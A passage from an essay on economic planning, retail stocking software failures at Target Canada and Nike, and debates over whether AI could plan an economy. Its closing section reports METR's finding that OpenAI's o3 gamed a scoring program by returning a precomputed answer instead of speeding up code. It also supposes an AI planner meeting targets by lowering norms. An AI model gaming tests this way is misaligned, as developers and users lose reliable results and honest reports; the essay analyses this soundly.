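The charges worked in both systems, cutting the excess by at least four fifths for a small loss of reward. The two networks together also did better than the older pair. But the researchers changed the buying method and the charges at the same time, so the test does not show how much the new charges contributed. The new charges probably added nothing to the reward, because the buying network was 2.1 points ahead without charges and only 1.6 points ahead with them. The simulation also treated every product as the same size. Even the best system went more than 10 per cent over the limit in about one week in nine, although the researchers note that many of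 the artificial limits were much tighter than real ones.

A large retailer has to coordinate its buying system with several others. *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (Maggiar, Dicker and Mahoney, 2024) lists separate systems for buying, removing, placing and transferring stock, controlling capacity and filling orders. A coordinating program passes tentative plans and prices among them until they reach a common plan. Some systems take a price and return a plan, as the branches did in the Dantzig-Wolfe method. Others take a plan and return the cost of changing it, much as the branches did in Kornai and Lipták's method. The new algorithm can use both kinds at once, so engineers don't have to rebuild large programs that already work. Its guarantee of reaching the best plan still requires convexity, so the guarantee does not cover the fixed costs that caused trouble in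 the paint example.

### How large are the gains?

Each year INFORMS, an association of specialists in operations research and analytics, gives the Franz Edelman Award for uses of mathematics with demonstrable results. The Danish shoe company ECCO is among this year's finalists (INFORMS, 2026). Its system restocks 536 shops in 27 countries and places nearly 300,000 orders a month. The system cut key operating costs by 1.09 per cent, saving several million euros a year.

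Another finalist was India's food distribution department, which optimised the transport of subsidised food, a larger version of the freight problems that Tolstoi and Kantorovich studied. The department estimates that this saves 2.5 billion rupees a year. Larger percentage savings usually apply to narrower costs. For example, INFORMS's *2026 Edelman Gala Celebrates Excellence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Meituan cut spoilage in its online grocery business by 20 per cent by moving and repricing food close to its expiry date.

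Prizewinners are likely to be better than average, so typical gains are probably smaller. Even ECCO's 1 per cent is worthwhile for a large firm, but it is far below the 50 to 70 per cent that Vallander promised Malenkov.

### Target's empty shelves in Canada

The American discount chain Target opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and sought protection from its creditors in January 2015. It had paid $1.8 billion for the store leases of Zellers, a Canadian chain. The Trade Commissioner Service's *Lessons from the greatest supply chain disaster in Canadian history* puts Target's first-year loss in Canada at $1 billion, and Fortune (2015) reports that even in the best case the Canadian business would not have made a profit before 2021.

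Target had its own supply software in the United States but chose a system from the German company SAP for Canada. ITBusiness.ca's *4 IT lessons learned from Target Canada’s failure* explains that staff then had to enter the data for 75,000 products by hand, rushing to be ready for the opening. Salsify's *The product content lesson that the Target Canada collapse taught us*, which draws on an investigation by the journalist Joe Castaldo, adds that young assistants with little experience did this work, and that the software did not alert them to mistakes. A later check found that only 30 per cent of the product data was accurate, compared with 98 to 99 per cent in the United States.

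It is unclear whether the 30 per cent counts correct entries or records with no mistakes. PYMNTS takes it to mean that about 70 per cent of all individual entries were wrong. If it counts records, the error rate could be much lower. For example, if each product's record has 30 entries and each entry is right 96 per cent of the time, only 29 per cent of the records will be free of mistakes.

One wrong entry can misdirect a product. Suppose a box is 12 inches wide and an assistant enters 12 centimetres. The software will plan to fit ten boxes side by side on a 120-centimetre shelf, but only three will fit. SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) describes similar errors in the units and bar codes for cartons arriving at Target's distribution centres, where more goods came in than went out.

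Managers knew about the problem before the opening. According to Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target*, they heard at daily meetings in February 2013 that the company was struggling to move products from the distribution centres to the shelves. Canadian Grocer reports that two people at one meeting argued strongly against opening on schedule, but the shops opened anyway.

*The untold tale of Target Canada's difficult birth*, a copy of Castaldo's article, reports that Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, then switched off automatic restocking, and employees had to walk round the shops checking each shelf. Customers could buy almost nothing shown on the front cover of one weekly flyer. Some products also appeared to staff at headquarters to be in stock when the shops had none, partly because some of the analysts in charge of restocking had deliberately turned off the feature that signalled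 the distribution centres to send more.

Bad data was one of several causes. Another Fortune article mentions high prices. Fortune also blames the shops' locations, though a better location would not have helped customers who found empty shelves.

### Nike's missing Jordans

In June 2000 the sportswear company Nike had trouble with planning software from the firm i2. The fullest account is CIO's *Nike Rebounds*. Many of its details come from lawsuits by shareholders, who had an interest in making the failure look bad. But Nike's managers admitted that the software was slow and had bugs, and that they hadn't trained the planners well enough.

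Nike used one i2 program to forecast demand and another to plan production, but the two followed different rules and stored their data in different formats. Nike had tens of millions of product numbers, which often made the system crash, and a single entry could take a minute to record. The software ignored some orders and duplicated others. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that some orders were duplicated because they went into both the old system and the new one. Factories in Asia received far too many orders for Air Garnett shoes and too few for Air Jordans.

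Accounts of the cost mix up several figures. Nike lost more than $100 million in sales, but Supply & Demand Chain Executive put the lost profit at up to $15 million for the quarter. When the chairman, Phil Knight, complained about what he was getting for $400 million, he was citing the budget for a whole programme of new software. Nike put the cost of the i2 part at $10 million, and Baseline at about $40 million.

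Nike needed a forecast because shops ordered 90 per cent of their shoes six months before delivery, but the manufacturing cycle took nine months. Factories therefore started making many shoes three months before the orders arrived. In spring 2001 the company moved most of its shoe planning to an SAP system that relied more on orders and less on forecasts, and it also worked on shortening the manufacturing cycle. Nike says that shoes made ahead of orders fell from 30 per cent of production to about 3 per cent, though a financial analyst doubted that the cycle had become as short as the company claimed.

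### What the systems depend on

Amazon's ordering software takes most of its prices from outside. It uses the supplier's price as the cost of a kettle, and works out the value of a sale from Amazon's selling price, which depends partly on competitors' prices because Amazon matches them. The software has to calculate prices only for a few things that Amazon does not buy or sell each week, such as warehouse space. Target and Nike also had outside prices. Both companies knew what their goods cost and could measure their mistakes in dollars.

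Profit also gives a firm a common goal, so the stocking rule can compare an unsold kettle with a disappointed customer. But people within the firm agree on that goal less than the formula suggests. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, write that experiments in Amazon's supply chain lack a "universal business performance measure", and that the people who judge the results often want different things. Suppose a new rule raises revenue by 100 but ties up another 400 in stock. A sales team might want to adopt it and a finance team might not. Ng and Imbens ask the experimenters to state how much of one result they would give up for another, which is in effect a small objective function, and then use it to calculate whether to adopt the rule.

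At Target, the analysts who switched off restocking no longer shared the company's goal. The change made their products appear to be in stock, which would have improved the analysts' own figures while customers found nothing to buy. Soviet managers had misreported for much the same reason. The accounts of Nike don't suggest such a conflict, since everyone there wanted more Jordans and fewer Garnetts.

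Target Canada and Nike both failed because of bad data. An established retailer records goods as they arrive and as they sell, so most of its figures come from events rather than from someone's report. Target Canada had no sales history of its own, and people had typed in its product data. Nike had plenty of orders, but its software lost or duplicated some of them. Even a successful system needs to check its inputs. The restocking software of the American pet retailer Chewy, another Edelman finalist, corrects unreliable data before placing orders.

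Customers and suppliers who can leave limit how long a bad plan lasts. Target's Canadian shoppers could go elsewhere, and the parent company closed the business because of its losses less than two years after it opened. Suppliers tried to recover money for goods the business had ordered in the 30 days before it sought court protection, according to Fortune (2015). This pressure was weaker at Nike, because shops had committed themselves months ahead and customers who wanted Air Jordans could not get them from another maker.

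A retailer that wants suppliers to join its planning also has to make it worth their while. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, point out that a firm can force its own departments to take part, but an outside supplier can refuse or give false costs. In their example a retailer wants 100 units, which it would prefer to receive as 40 at one warehouse and 60 at another. The supplier would find it much cheaper to send 10 and 90:

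| Units to each warehouse | Retailer's costs | Supplier's costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | $220 | $610 | $830 |
| 10 and 90 | $250 | $460 | $710 |

The supplier pays the retailer $30 for its extra costs and a fixed fee of, say, $50. The supplier saves $150, so it is still $70 better off. It would refuse a fee of more than $120. It has no reason to lie, because the payment for each plan depends only on the retailer's costs, and false figures could only lead the computer to choose a plan that suits the supplier less well. The retailer, however, runs the calculation and could collect more by overstating its own costs. Bergemann and colleagues offer this as theory and report no trial results.

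Frequent correction keeps small mistakes from growing. If Amazon orders 130 kettles and sells 60, the next order takes account of the 70 still in the warehouse. Some errors take longer to find. Ng and Imbens note that a change in buying rules takes weeks to affect revenue, because suppliers have to deliver the goods and customers have to buy them. Correction failed at Target and Nike. Target had turned off automatic restocking, and some of its records still showed goods on empty shelves. Nike's forecasting program deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks, so planners could not look up what they had asked a factory to make. Because the manufacturing cycle was nine months, a wrong order could be far into production before anyone noticed.

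People must also be able to overrule the computer and know when they should. At Target, staff sensibly checked the shelves by hand because the system did not work, but analysts also overrode it to hide shortages. Nike's planners at first had too little training and too few records to catch the bad orders. Programmers, testers and business staff later had to move data between the two programs by hand, as often as once a week, and consultants built databases to bypass parts of the software. Nike then kept its statistical models but had people check the results. Planners trusted the models most for shoes that sold reliably, such as those with Michael Jordan's name on them. For new shoes, Nike's head of operations found it more useful to talk to the shops.

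## Do large firms and modern AI show that an economy could now be planned?

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that large-scale planning already works inside the biggest capitalist firms. They compared Walmart, the American retailer, with the economy of Sweden or Switzerland. Walmart's departments do not trade with one another, so managers have to plan what each shop receives. They reasoned that if a company can do this for profit, a democratic society could do it to meet people's needs.

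Walmart's planning is centralised. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how the company began linking every shop to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, a system automatically wrote each shop's restocking orders and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, not in the shops, chose what each shop would stock.

The comparison with Sweden overstates how much Walmart plans. A company's sales include the value of what it bought from other firms, while a country's output counts each stage of production only once. If Walmart buys a kettle for $20 and sells it for $28, its sales rise by $28, but it adds at most $8 to national output, and other firms planned the rest.

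### Why firms stop growing

The economist Herbert Simon made a more general case in 1991, which Shalizi quotes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green over both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations, where bosses and routines coordinate them. Anyone who holds that only prices can coordinate complex work has to explain why so much of it is coordinated inside organisations.

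But Simon's picture has many separate green areas rather than one. Ronald Coase had explained why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Using a market costs money, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree a price and check the work. Managing the work inside the firm costs money too, and that cost rises as managers take on more. A firm stops growing when it would cost more to take on another activity than to buy it from outside.

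A hypothetical retailer could run four services itself or buy them from outside. Buying each one costs 5 a month in searching and bargaining. Managing the first in-house costs 2, the second 3, the third 4 and the fourth 6, because the fourth overstretches the managers. The retailer will therefore run three and buy the fourth. By this reasoning, Walmart's size shows how much a retailer can profitably plan when it can buy everything else, but it is weak evidence that Walmart could also run the steelworks and farms.

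Buying everything else also spares a firm the hardest decisions. Walmart does not have to decide whether scarce copper should go into kettles or power cables. When copper runs short, kettle makers raise their prices and Walmart orders fewer kettles. Other people design the goods it chooses from, and customers decide which to buy. If it plans badly enough, it loses money and its customers go to other shops, as happened to Target in Canada. A national planner would have to make all these decisions, and customers could not switch to a competitor if it made them badly.

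### Planning in hours of labour

Paul Cockshott, the computer scientist whose plan-balancing program was described earlier, and the economist Allin Cottrell argue that modern computers make possible a different kind of planning from the one the Soviet Union tried. Their argument does not depend on Walmart. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, compare the usual lesson of the collapse to concluding from the Hindenburg airship disaster that nobody could ever build a safe flying machine.

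They accept much of the criticism of Soviet practice. In the mid-1980s, they report, Gosplan, the supply committee and the ministries together tracked about 200,000 products in an economy that made 24 million. They agree that a plan must cover every product in full detail, because without a market an enterprise cannot know what others need unless the planners tell it. They also blame the Soviet habit of starting from targets for steel and coal instead of from the goods people finally use, and wages so low that factories had little reason to save labour.

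In their scheme, people earn one labour token for each hour of work and pay a flat tax. Citizens vote on how to divide work broadly between investment, public services and personal consumption. Computers work out how many hours each product takes, including the hours spent making its materials. If a coat takes 2 hours to sew and uses 3 metres of cloth, and each metre took 2 hours to make, the coat's labour content is 8 hours.

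Shops start by charging that number of tokens, then adjust the price by Lange's trial and error until sales match supply. Planners then compare the price with the labour content. With invented figures:

| Product | Labour content, hours | Price at which supply matches demand, tokens | Price divided by labour | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | Make more |
| Kettles | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No change |
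| Boots | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | Make fewer |

This removes two of the optimal planners' difficulties. Shoppers choose between coats and kettles themselves, so nobody has to write an objective function that weighs one against the other. Planners can also use a rising price to measure a shortage, which they could not do with the record of 1,000 pairs of boots sold.

The scheme is much less convincing for materials and machines, which have no shops of this kind. Suppose a flat can be heated with gas for 5 hours of labour or with coal for 6. If a gas field runs dry, the remaining gas may take no more labour to extract than before, so gas will still look better in the accounts. A market price or a shadow price would rise, giving some users a reason to switch to coal. Cottrell and Cockshott's planners would discover that the plan needs more gas than the country has, but they could not work out from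 the labour accounts who should give it up. Cottrell and Cockshott say they have answered the objection about natural resources in another paper.

The ratchet effect would also remain. Under the proposal, each plant would have to meet its targets within a fixed labour budget, which would encourage it to save hours. But if planners cut next year's budget whenever a plant needs fewer hours, its manager has a reason to hide the saving. An industry whose products sell for more than their labour content would receive more workers and machines, which gives some reward for efficiency. It is unclear how far that reward would outweigh the threat of a tighter budget.

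### The algorithm and its running time

To balance such a plan, Cockshott's program moves stocks between industries in these steps:

1. For each industry, find the input that limits its output.
2. Take away any stocks the industry cannot use for lack of that input, and put them in a common reserve.
3. Score each product by how far its net output is from the target.
4. Give the reserve to the industries with the worst scores first, up to the average score.
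5. Scale back the industries with above-average scores and return what they release to the reserve.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the total score hardly improves.

The program squares each shortfall to set the penalty, so an output 20 per cent below target scores −0.04 and one 40 per cent below scores −0.16. Two products that are each 20 per cent short are therefore penalised less than one that is 40 per cent short, so the program spreads shortages across products.

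Cockshott says the running time grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of products. Going from a thousand products to a million would therefore take about 2,000 times as long, compared with a billion times as long for a method whose running time grows with the cube of N. In his tests, a computer doing fewer than a million calculations a second balanced 3,705 industries in just over 320 seconds. He projected a similar time for 12 million products on a supercomputer of the day.

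The projection was reasonable. The test used at most about 86,000 calculations per industry. At that rate, allowing for the logarithmic factor, 12 million products would need about 2 trillion calculations, or two seconds on a machine that does a trillion a second. The simulated industries had only 13 or 25 inputs each, so the calculation for real ones might take ten or twenty times longer, which is still under a minute.

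Calculating the labour content of each product is no harder. Cottrell and Cockshott calculated that the schoolbook method would take over 30,000 years for 10 million products on a machine doing a billion multiplications a second. Repeated approximation, using only the inputs each product needs, would take 63 seconds, they estimated.

These times cover only the arithmetic, using data that somebody has already supplied. In Cockshott's tests, the program that generated the economies also gave them enough stock to meet the targets.

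### The café manager and headquarters

Hayek argued that decisions should be left to the people on the spot because their knowledge could not be passed to a central planner. In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig asked what would happen if AI allowed that knowledge to be passed on, and worked out the answer for a business such as a chain of cafés.

In their model, either headquarters owns the cafés or each manager owns one. Before trading begins, managers decide how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. They later bargain with headquarters over the profit. A manager who owns the café could carry on alone, so he or she gets a bigger share and has more reason to make the effort. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés it owns, which makes each manager's effort more productive.

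Write λ for the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α for the fraction of that value, without coordination, that the manager could get alone. With two cafés, and leaving out what is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the business. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if

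λ > 1 + 3α

Coordination has to make managers' effort more than 1.3 times as valuable if they could get a tenth of the value on their own, and more than 2.5 times as valuable if they could get half.

None of this applies while the manager's knowledge is stuck in the manager's head. Headquarters could then own the ovens but could not use them well without the manager, so local ownership always wins. AI changes the answer if it can turn that knowledge into records that headquarters can use. AI can also raise the number of cafés that headquarters can handle. For N cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

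λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.1, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | Value of effort must multiply by more than |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that very powerful AI would bring larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They cite retail as early evidence, since the four largest American firms' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields was already using a computer to schedule dough mixing and free samples in its shops. Most of the growth in the largest retailers' share happened before modern AI, so it is better evidence about computers and chain stores than about what AI will do.

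AI could also favour decentralisation. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while a franchise's local routines are already in a manual. If AI gives a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain, the owner has less need of the chain. In Coase's terms, AI can lower the cost of both managing work inside a firm and buying it from outside, and the size of firms depends on which cost falls faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but expect coordination to matter more.

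Goldfarb also doubts that this model supports conclusions about socialism. The doubt is justified, because everyone in the model bargains over a profit measured in money and nobody lies about costs. A larger firm in a market economy still has prices, rivals and owners, and the model does not cover what would happen without them.

### Would AI "bury Hayek"?

Acemoglu (2023) had already suggested that AI might change Hayek's argument, but the dispute intensified sharply in August 2026. Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, wrote that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time (excerpted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). He imagined an AI with access to the data from every device and transaction, and wrote that it "would surely bury Hayek".

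The economist Saifedean Ammous replied that Sandbu had answered the wrong critic of planning. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), he argues that the real obstacle is the lack of owners who stand to gain or lose, as Mises described. This argument is weak on arithmetic, since linear programming can price a machine that nobody owns, but stronger on motives, because an owner who misjudges what a machine is worth loses money.

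For Sandbu to be right, AI would have to compute a plan, capture knowledge that people have never written down, and receive truthful reports. There is much better evidence for the first than for the other two.

### Computing the plan

Large computers could probably calculate a detailed plan that allows fractional quantities, as the earlier estimates suggested, and the methods do not need modern AI. Electricity grids already run on central calculations of this kind. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* describes how American grid operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, for each place and hour and sometimes for every five minutes. A computer then works out which power stations should run. The calculation can include yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a station, which ordinary linear programming cannot handle. But electricity is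 a single product, and the costs in the calculation come from companies that bid to make money.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) offers a mathematical objection. It treats economic calculation as an undecidable problem, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every economy the paper's formal language can describe, whether some allocation would achieve a given goal. Particular plans can still be solved, and a linear programme of any size always has a procedure that settles it. According to the paper, its argument also does not rule out an all-knowing planner.

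Simulations with learning planners have so far tackled much smaller tasks. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) describes the AI Economist, a simulation of a small island economy in which both the people and a planner learn from experience. The planner sets only the taxes and the people decide for themselves what to do, so the simulation tests tax policy, not production planning.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that any such test is difficult because tastes, techniques and local conditions change while the system is running. A simulation that gives the planner a complete table of data, as Cockshott's did, leaves out the part of the problem Hayek thought decisive.

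### Knowledge nobody has written down

AI has learned some skills that people cannot fully explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", used driving as an example, and computers now drive cars. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* accepts this case but argues that business is different. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks to extend a loan. A model could be trained on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out the handshake or the pauses.

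*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines office work, which is a test closer to business than driving is. Customer-support staff received suggestions from an AI system trained on earlier conversations. They resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and less experienced workers gained most. The system had evidently learned some of what the best workers did. However, the computer already had a record of their work because it consisted of typed conversations, whereas the Gosplan specialist who knew which bridges could not carry a cement lorry had left no such record.

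Rare cases are also harder for a model because it has few examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but expect the gap to shrink as AI improves. That is a fair expectation for facts that cameras, sensors or better questions could reveal.

It is less clear how a planner could learn about goods that do not yet exist. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, went ahead anyway. Cosmos Institute argues that people wanted a Walkman partly because they had seen one, so no earlier data could have contained that wish. But Morita was at the top of a large organisation. The case shows that somebody must be able to act against a forecast and bear the loss if the forecast is right. A planned economy could in principle pay for such gambles, though its planners would have to let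 people make products that their own forecasts predicted would fail.

Planning could also cut off the data the AI needs. Streetwise Professor notes that Sandbu's AI would learn from market transactions that would stop once the AI made the decisions. When copper gets more expensive, some builders switch to plastic pipes and others keep buying copper, and an AI can learn from this who needs copper most. If planners allocate the copper, builders don't make that choice. Cottrell and Cockshott's token shops would preserve such evidence for consumer goods, but not for copper.

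The AI company Thinking Machines shares these doubts. It told *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 that planning fails because useful knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, a statement the blogger DBx (2026) quotes with approval. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues that AI does not make central planning workable for states or firms. The claim about firms is too sweeping if it includes tasks such as ordering stock, because Amazon's trial found a clear gain from using a central system for that task.

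### Truthful reports

AI could make some lies easier to detect. A camera in the store would have shown that the Ovruch potatoes did not exist. Satellite pictures could help planners estimate a cotton harvest, but the invented Uzbek cotton was only about 5 per cent of the target, so an estimate would need a margin of error smaller than that to expose it.

Spare capacity is harder to detect, because a camera cannot record what a factory could have made. Comparing similar factories would not help if they all hid a tenth of their capacity, because none would stand out. Streetwise Professor observes that firms struggle to get private information out of their employees, despite accounting systems and pay schemes designed for the purpose.

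The electricity auctions are open to the same kind of false report that misdirected steel in the earlier example. Suppose a region needs 100 units of power, and the operator pays every station the cost of the dearest one in use. Three stations can each supply 60 units:

| | Cost per unit | Supply if all are honest | Supply if A reports only 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 20 | 60 | 30 |
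| Station B | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Station C | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| **Price per unit** | | **30** | **50** |
| **Profit of station A** | | **600** | **900** |

Hiding half its capacity raises station A's profit by half and raises the cost of producing the region's power from 2,400 to 2,900. An inspector might discover that station A could have supplied more, but AI could also help the owner fake convincing records of a breakdown.

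A planner could instead pay for honest answers, as the Soviet bonus scheme of 1971 tried to do. But a planner with AI could break the terms as easily as Gosplan could.

### Plan targets and training scores

The AI might also learn to meet its target in the wrong way. A model judged by automatic tests, for example, may write code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the developers wanted. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often have a program score its attempts, and the score stands in for what they want, much as tonnes stood in for useful equipment. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such scores to employment contracts, which also cannot list everything the employer wants.

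AI models do this in practice. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task the model had to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that.

The comparison with Soviet managers is only partial. A manager who hid spare steel knew how much he had and why hiding it was useful. Training can produce cheating without any such plan, because attempts that happened to exploit a fault in the test scored well. Still, when METR asked o3 afterwards whether its approach was what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. The model could evidently distinguish the score from the purpose, but its correct answers don't show that it had planned to deceive.

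Managers also bargained over their targets, but a model in ordinary training does not negotiate its score with its developers. Developers can also run the model on the same task a thousand times, change the test and train it again, whereas Gosplan could not rerun a year to see what a factory would have done under a different target.

These differences would make an AI planner easier to test than a ministry, but its developers would still have to choose what to reward. If they rewarded it for producing plans that balanced, it might learn to balance them by lowering the norms, as a human planner could.
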